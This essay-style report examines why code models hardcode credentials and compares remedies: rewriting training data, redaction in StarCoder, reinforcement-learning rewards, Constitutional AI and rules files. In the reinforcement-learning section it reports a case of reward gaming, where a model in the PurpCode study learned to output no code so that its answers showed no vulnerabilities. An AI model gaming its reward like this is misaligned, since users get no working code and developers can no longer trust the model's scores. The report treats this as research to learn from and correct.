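It also matters whether the filter runs the code. *DeepSeek-Coder* (2024) describes a filter that used a compiler, a quality model and a set of rules to remove code with syntax errors, poor readability or poor structure. A compiler accepts both a hardcoded key and an environment lookup, so that part of the filter should have had no effect on the ratio between them. A filter that executes each file could have a large effect.

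The same bias could arise after pretraining. In reinforcement learning for code, a model writes programs, a sandbox tests them, and training reinforces the ones that pass. If the sandbox has no environment variables set, programs that look up credentials there could fail, and the model could learn to hardcode them instead. Removing hardcoded credentials from the pretraining data would not prevent this. How often it happens is unknown, and many training exercises probably need no credentials.

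### An experiment that would settle it

Someone could test the causal claim by training otherwise identical models on three versions of the same code. The first version is unchanged. In the second, a program replaces each hardcoded credential with a new random string of the same format. In the third, the program rewrites each of those lines to read an environment variable and adds `import os` where the file needs it.

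The second model could not memorize the original keys, but it should hardcode credentials as often as the first. If Ayrey and Leon are right, the third should do so much less. A clear difference between the second and third models would show the effect of the examples, separate from any effect of leaked keys.

The rewriting would have to cover dead keys, placeholders and documentation as well as live keys. It would have to skip browser JavaScript, which can't read environment variables. Rewriting lines is better than deleting files, because deletion would also remove much of what the model learns about Stripe and Slack.

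Each model should then answer many requests for code that uses different services, with repeated trials for each. After that, all three should go through the same post-training and answer the requests again. If the difference disappeared, the pretraining data would explain how the habit starts but would matter little to users of the finished product. If all three models hardcoded more after post-training than before, the rewards would be a likely cause. *Hubble* shows that an experiment of this size is possible outside the largest companies.

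A much cheaper test could use OLMo, because its training data is public. For each of a few dozen services, a researcher could count the hardcoded and safe examples in the corpus, then measure how often the model, before post-training, hardcodes a key for that service. If the model hardcoded keys more often for services with a higher share of hardcoded examples, the argument would be considerably stronger, though the correlation could have another cause. For instance, a service used mostly by beginners would have more hardcoded examples and would also be more likely to appear in prompts that read like a tutorial, so the researcher would need to word the requests identically for every service.

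## Filtering the data, training the model, checking the output

Rewriting the hardcoded credentials in a training corpus would test whether they cause models to hardcode credentials, and it would also be a remedy. Developers could more easily scan the corpus for live keys and get the owners to revoke them, or replace each key with a marker. Here is the Stripe line from the start of the report after each treatment.

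```python
stripe.api_key = "sk_live_9fK2..."             # scan, then revoke the key
stripe.api_key = "REDACTED"                    # redact
stripe.api_key = os.environ["STRIPE_API_KEY"]  # rewrite
```

Revoking a leaked key makes it useless to a thief but doesn't change the text the model trains on. Redacting the key prevents the model from memorizing it, but the redacted line still teaches the model to write a literal string there. Only rewriting the line to remove the hardcoded string prevents the model from learning either the key or the practice of hardcoding.

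In the earlier example of 600 hardcoded lines and 400 safe ones, redacting all 600 keys would leave the rate of hardcoding at 60%. Deleting half of the hardcoded lines would lower the rate to 43%. Rewriting half of them would lower it to 30%, because each rewritten line also becomes a safe example.

### Redaction in StarCoder's training data

BigCode, the research project behind The Stack, redacted keys before training its code model, StarCoder. According to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023), the project worried that the model would repeat private tokens and passwords, and removing specific information from a trained model was still an unsolved problem.

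Keys were hard to find. *StarCoder* (2023) reports that an existing scanner, detect-secrets, found 49% of the keys in a test set, and that fewer than 4% of the strings it flagged as keys were keys. BigCode therefore paid 1,399 people in 35 countries to mark personal data in 12,000 code files, and trained a detection model on their labels. This model found 81% of the keys and 96% of the passwords, and 62% of the strings it flagged as keys were correct. These figures are rough because the test set had only 118 keys. The Governance Card gives the detector a score of 90% on a measure that combines missed items and false alarms, but its score for keys was 70%.

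BigCode replaced each detected key or password with `<KEY>` or `<PASSWORD>`. To reduce false alarms, it ignored supposed keys that were shorter than nine characters or didn't look random, so a placeholder such as `"your-api-key"` would probably have stayed in the data. StarCoder therefore trained on ordinary placeholders, the new markers and the keys that the detector missed, all of which are examples of hardcoding.

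BigCode released the redacted data separately, so developers who download the original Stack still get the keys. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes using the same detector, unchanged, for the next generation of the model.

### Who should clean the data

Leon argues that Common Crawl should not have to redact secrets, because it exists to provide a free copy of the public web for uses including research like his. That seems right, since his scan would have been impossible if Common Crawl had redacted them. This leaves redaction to whoever turns the archive into training data.

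Ayrey doesn't blame Hugging Face or the dataset authors for the leaks. He wants AI developers to scan a dataset before training, even if its publisher has already scanned it, but he doesn't say what they should do with a file that contains a key. Deleting only the files with live keys would leave most of the hardcoded examples in place.

Ayrey relies on revocation to deal with the leaked keys themselves. Leon writes in *TruffleHog Partners With Hugging Face to Scan for Secrets* that Hugging Face already runs TruffleHog on every upload and emails the user when it finds a live secret. Ayrey says many people don't act on these alerts. Often they couldn't revoke the key anyway, because it isn't theirs. Of the live Hugging Face tokens he could trace, about 700 came from someone else's leak and only 63 belonged to the person or organization that published the dataset. He also recommends that the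 services that issue keys revoke them in bulk, which would avoid this problem.

### Using one model to clean another's data

To address the habit of hardcoding credentials, Leon proposed that one model could remove insecure coding practices from another's training data, though in December 2024 he thought this was a long way off. He also pointed out that the output of today's models may become training data for later ones, so a habit that developers don't correct could reinforce itself.

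*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) tested a similar idea on a small scale, repairing flawed code in fine-tuning data instead of removing it. GPT-4o wrote about 10,000 pairs of programs, one insecure and one supposedly secure. Security scanners found flaws in 37.4% of the supposedly secure programs. The researchers gave GPT-4o the scanners' findings and asked it to revise its code, which reduced the share to 12.7%.

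They then trained StarCoder2, a model with seven billion parameters, to prefer the secure program in each pair. The programs it wrote were insecure 30.7% of the time after training on the unrevised data and 11.4% of the time after training on the revised data. Deleting the remaining flawed examples made almost no difference, and further rounds of revision made the code overcomplicated without improving the trained model. The same two scanners guided the revisions and graded the results, so the improvement is probably somewhat exaggerated, but it is still good evidence that one model can improve another's fine-tuning data. Hardcoded credentials were one of the two most common flaws in StarCoder2's code, and the training made them less common.

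A model that had never seen a hardcoded key might fail to recognize one when a user asked it to review a program. Nobody seems to have trained such a model, but labeled examples probably matter more for recognition than unlabeled ones. In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested how well models detect vulnerable code. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a coding model, caught 11% of the vulnerable samples. Qwen3-8B, a general model of similar size, caught 56% before the researchers trained it on labeled examples with explanations, and 81% afterward. About four in ten of Qwen3-8B's warnings were wrong both before and after that training.

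A developer could rewrite hardcoded credentials in ordinary code and keep the examples that explain the mistake. A filter that deleted every document containing a hardcoded key would also delete many security tutorials, which show the insecure line next to the secure one.

### Reinforcement learning

Post-training can change the habit without changing the original corpus. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores several of the model's programs for the same request, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. a16z's chapter list for Ayrey's podcast segment includes "the pitfalls of reinforcement learning". The list gives no details, but recent studies of secure code suggest several pitfalls.

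The first concerns how the grader weighs security against working code. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) uses a simple reward,

*R* = 0.6*F* + 0.4*S*,

where *F* is the share of tests that the program passes and *S* is a security score from a scanner, from 0 to 1. Take the earlier case of a sandbox with no environment variables set, and suppose that the tests use a stand-in for Stripe that accepts any key. A program with a hardcoded key passes every test but gets no credit for security, so it scores 0.6. One that calls `os.environ` fails every test and scores 0.4. Training would then reinforce hardcoding even though the reward includes security. With a dummy value for the variable, the safe program would score 1.0. *SecureCodeRL* doesn't show how well its security score works in practice, because every program in the pilot evaluation passed the scan.

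Another difficulty is that the model has to write a safe program at least occasionally. Wu and colleagues used a common method that compares each program's reward *r* with the others for the same request:

advantage = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation.

Reinforcement learning makes a program more likely if it scores above the average of the model's attempts at the same request. If the model hardcodes the key in every attempt and every attempt scores 0.6, none is above the average and the model learns nothing from that request. Reinforcement learning therefore works best when the earlier training data included enough safe examples for the model to write a safe program in some of its attempts.

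Models can also learn to score well without doing the task. In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) found that their model learned to write no code, since an empty answer contains no vulnerabilities. They changed the reward for secure-coding tasks so that only secure code earned full marks. A refusal earned 0.8, because the model also had to learn to refuse malicious requests.

### Constitutional AI

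Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaces some of the human feedback in post-training with a model's judgments based on written principles. A principle against hardcoding might read: "Choose the answer that keeps credentials out of the source code and explains how to supply them when the program runs." It would need exceptions for browser JavaScript and for keys that belong in web pages, such as those for Google Maps.

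In the first stage, the model answers a request. Suppose the request is for code that charges a dollar through Stripe, and the model hardcodes the key. The developers then prompt the model to critique its answer against the principle. The model writes that anyone with the file would have the key, and changes the line to read the key from an environment variable. The developers fine-tune the model on the original request and the revised answer, so that it learns to write the better version on the first try.

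In the second stage, the model writes two answers to each request, and a model picks the one that better follows the principle. Developers train a separate preference model on many such choices and use its scores as the reward for reinforcement learning. The preference model evaluates code without running it, so the safe program isn't penalized if an environment variable is unset. But it may also approve code that doesn't work, so developers would still want tests.

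Leon suggested Constitutional AI for a slightly different purpose, to stop models from "inadvertently reproducing or exposing sensitive information." A principle against hardcoding would help with that too, since code that reads a key from an environment variable doesn't need to contain a memorized one. But the key would still be in the model, and someone might extract it with a prompt designed to do so.

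Of these studies, *PurpCode* comes closest to testing the idea. Liu and colleagues gave a model written security rules and asked it to work through the relevant ones before writing code. They kept the answers that passed automatic checks and fine-tuned the model on them with only a short reminder of the rules, so that it learned to recall the rules on its own. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning. They report that the resulting model was safer than OpenAI's o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on security benchmarks, without becoming worse at coding. The main difference from Constitutional AI is that a conventional code scanner, rather than a model, judged whether the code was secure.

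### Does the secure code still work?

Some training methods have produced a lot of code that is secure but broken. SafeCoder (2024) fine-tuned models on security fixes from GitHub. *ProSec* (2024) elicits vulnerable code from a model and then trains the model to prefer a corrected version, reportedly without making it less useful.

Wu and colleagues retested both methods alongside their own, SecCoderX, which uses reinforcement learning. They scored each program for security and for how well it worked. The table shows their average results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on two security benchmarks. The last column counts working code only if it is also secure.

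| Version of the model | Secure | Working | Secure and working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.6% | 57.3% | 32.5% |
| SafeCoder | 43.7% | 40.4% | 20.2% |
| *ProSec* | 48.3% | 37.2% | 20.5% |
| SecCoderX | 54.0% | 56.3% | 35.8% |

With either older method, the model produced much less code that was both secure and working than it had before. The researchers were comparing these rivals with their own method and had to reproduce this version of *ProSec* themselves, so independent confirmation would be useful. Their own method's improvement is also modest, at 3.4 percentage points, which they describe as about 10%.

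SafeCoder's effect on general coding ability depends on the starting model. On general coding tests, it improved the older CodeLlama-7B but made both Qwen models worse. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* likewise found that SafeCoder improved the general coding of four older models. Fine-tuning on an extra set of good programs probably helps a weak model but harms one that has already had thorough post-training.

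That study's method suits hardcoding well because it concentrates training on the parts where the secure and insecure programs differ. For a Stripe key, that would be little more than the text after the equals sign. With this method, the share of StarCoder2's programs that were insecure fell from 56.3% to 11.4%, while the model's success rate on a general coding test rose from 33.2% to 38.9%. When training wasn't restricted to the differing parts, 32.0% of its programs were insecure. GPT-4o, prompted to consider security, wrote insecure programs 53.2% of the time but solved 87.7% of the general coding problems, so few programmers would have switched from it to the safer model.

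*On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* compared fine-tuning with three ways of prompting on ten tasks, one of them about hardcoded credentials. Fine-tuning removed far more weaknesses than any of the prompting methods. But the training examples were secure answers to the same ten tasks, so the result doesn't show that a model would avoid hardcoding credentials in tasks outside its training examples. Some fixes also introduced new flaws, most often in code that checks user input.

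### Rules files

Programmers can't retrain a commercial model, but they can save standing instructions in a rules file, which editors such as Cursor and VS Code add to every request. Leon's example describes the model as a security engineer with more than thirty years of experience and includes the instruction "You never suggest hardcoded credentials or other insecure code patterns."

The second sentence is probably the useful one. A direct ban on hardcoding worked well for the agents that Saebo and colleagues tested, whereas a general request for secure code made little difference in *Broken by Default*. A study of GitHub Copilot users, *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), also found that clear, specific security instructions made secure code more likely, though Copilot remained far from fully secure.

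Leon himself raised the main objection to his advice, which is that anyone who knows to forbid hardcoded credentials hardly needs the rule, while the beginners who need it don't know to write it. Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects*. They collected 12,110 rules files for Cursor and read a random sample of 65, including some in a newer format. The files mostly dealt with code quality and project structure and contained little about security. Two-thirds of the collected files had never changed after they were created. These people had at least written or copied a rules file, so the average beginner probably does less.

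Leon proposes that companies that make code editors put security instructions in their system prompts. These instructions would reach everyone who uses the editor, including people who have never heard of an environment variable.

### Output filters, commit scans and review

An editor can also check the model's code before showing it. In Leon's test, VS Code's filter only labelled the hardcoded credentials, and he asked why it didn't fix the code first. He thought filtering by the application was the best hope in the short to medium term. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code* cites an experiment in which Copilot Chat fixed up to 55.5% of the weaknesses in its code after receiving a scanner's warnings. To correct the habit of hardcoding credentials, such a filter has to flag placeholders as well as real keys.

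A programmer can also scan for keys at the moment of commit by installing a hook, a small program that Git runs before it saves a commit, and having it reject any commit that contains a key. This prevents the leak whether the key came from the model's memory, from a `.env` file that an agent copied, or from the user. It doesn't change the model's habit of hardcoding credentials, and it rightly lets placeholders through. Unlike the emails that Hugging Face sends, a hook makes the programmer deal with the key before the commit can go ahead.

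False alarms are the main practical problem. If a scanner is wrong as often as detect-secrets was in BigCode's test, people will soon turn it off. TruffleHog's verified mode avoids most false alarms but misses any key it can't check. Private projects need these scans too. According to TFiR's interview with McDaniel, internal repositories are six times as likely to leak secrets as public ones, because developers feel safe there. The figure doesn't measure how many leaks scanning prevents.

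Leon's remaining advice is to review everything a model writes. A hardcoded key is easier to spot than most flaws, but a beginner may not know it is a problem. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code* cites research indicating that even experienced developers may overestimate how well they spot security flaws. The last chapter of Ayrey's segment is titled "Buddy System - AI / Human reviews". For a beginner, the most useful part of such a system would be a second model that explains why the key shouldn't be in the code and how to move it.
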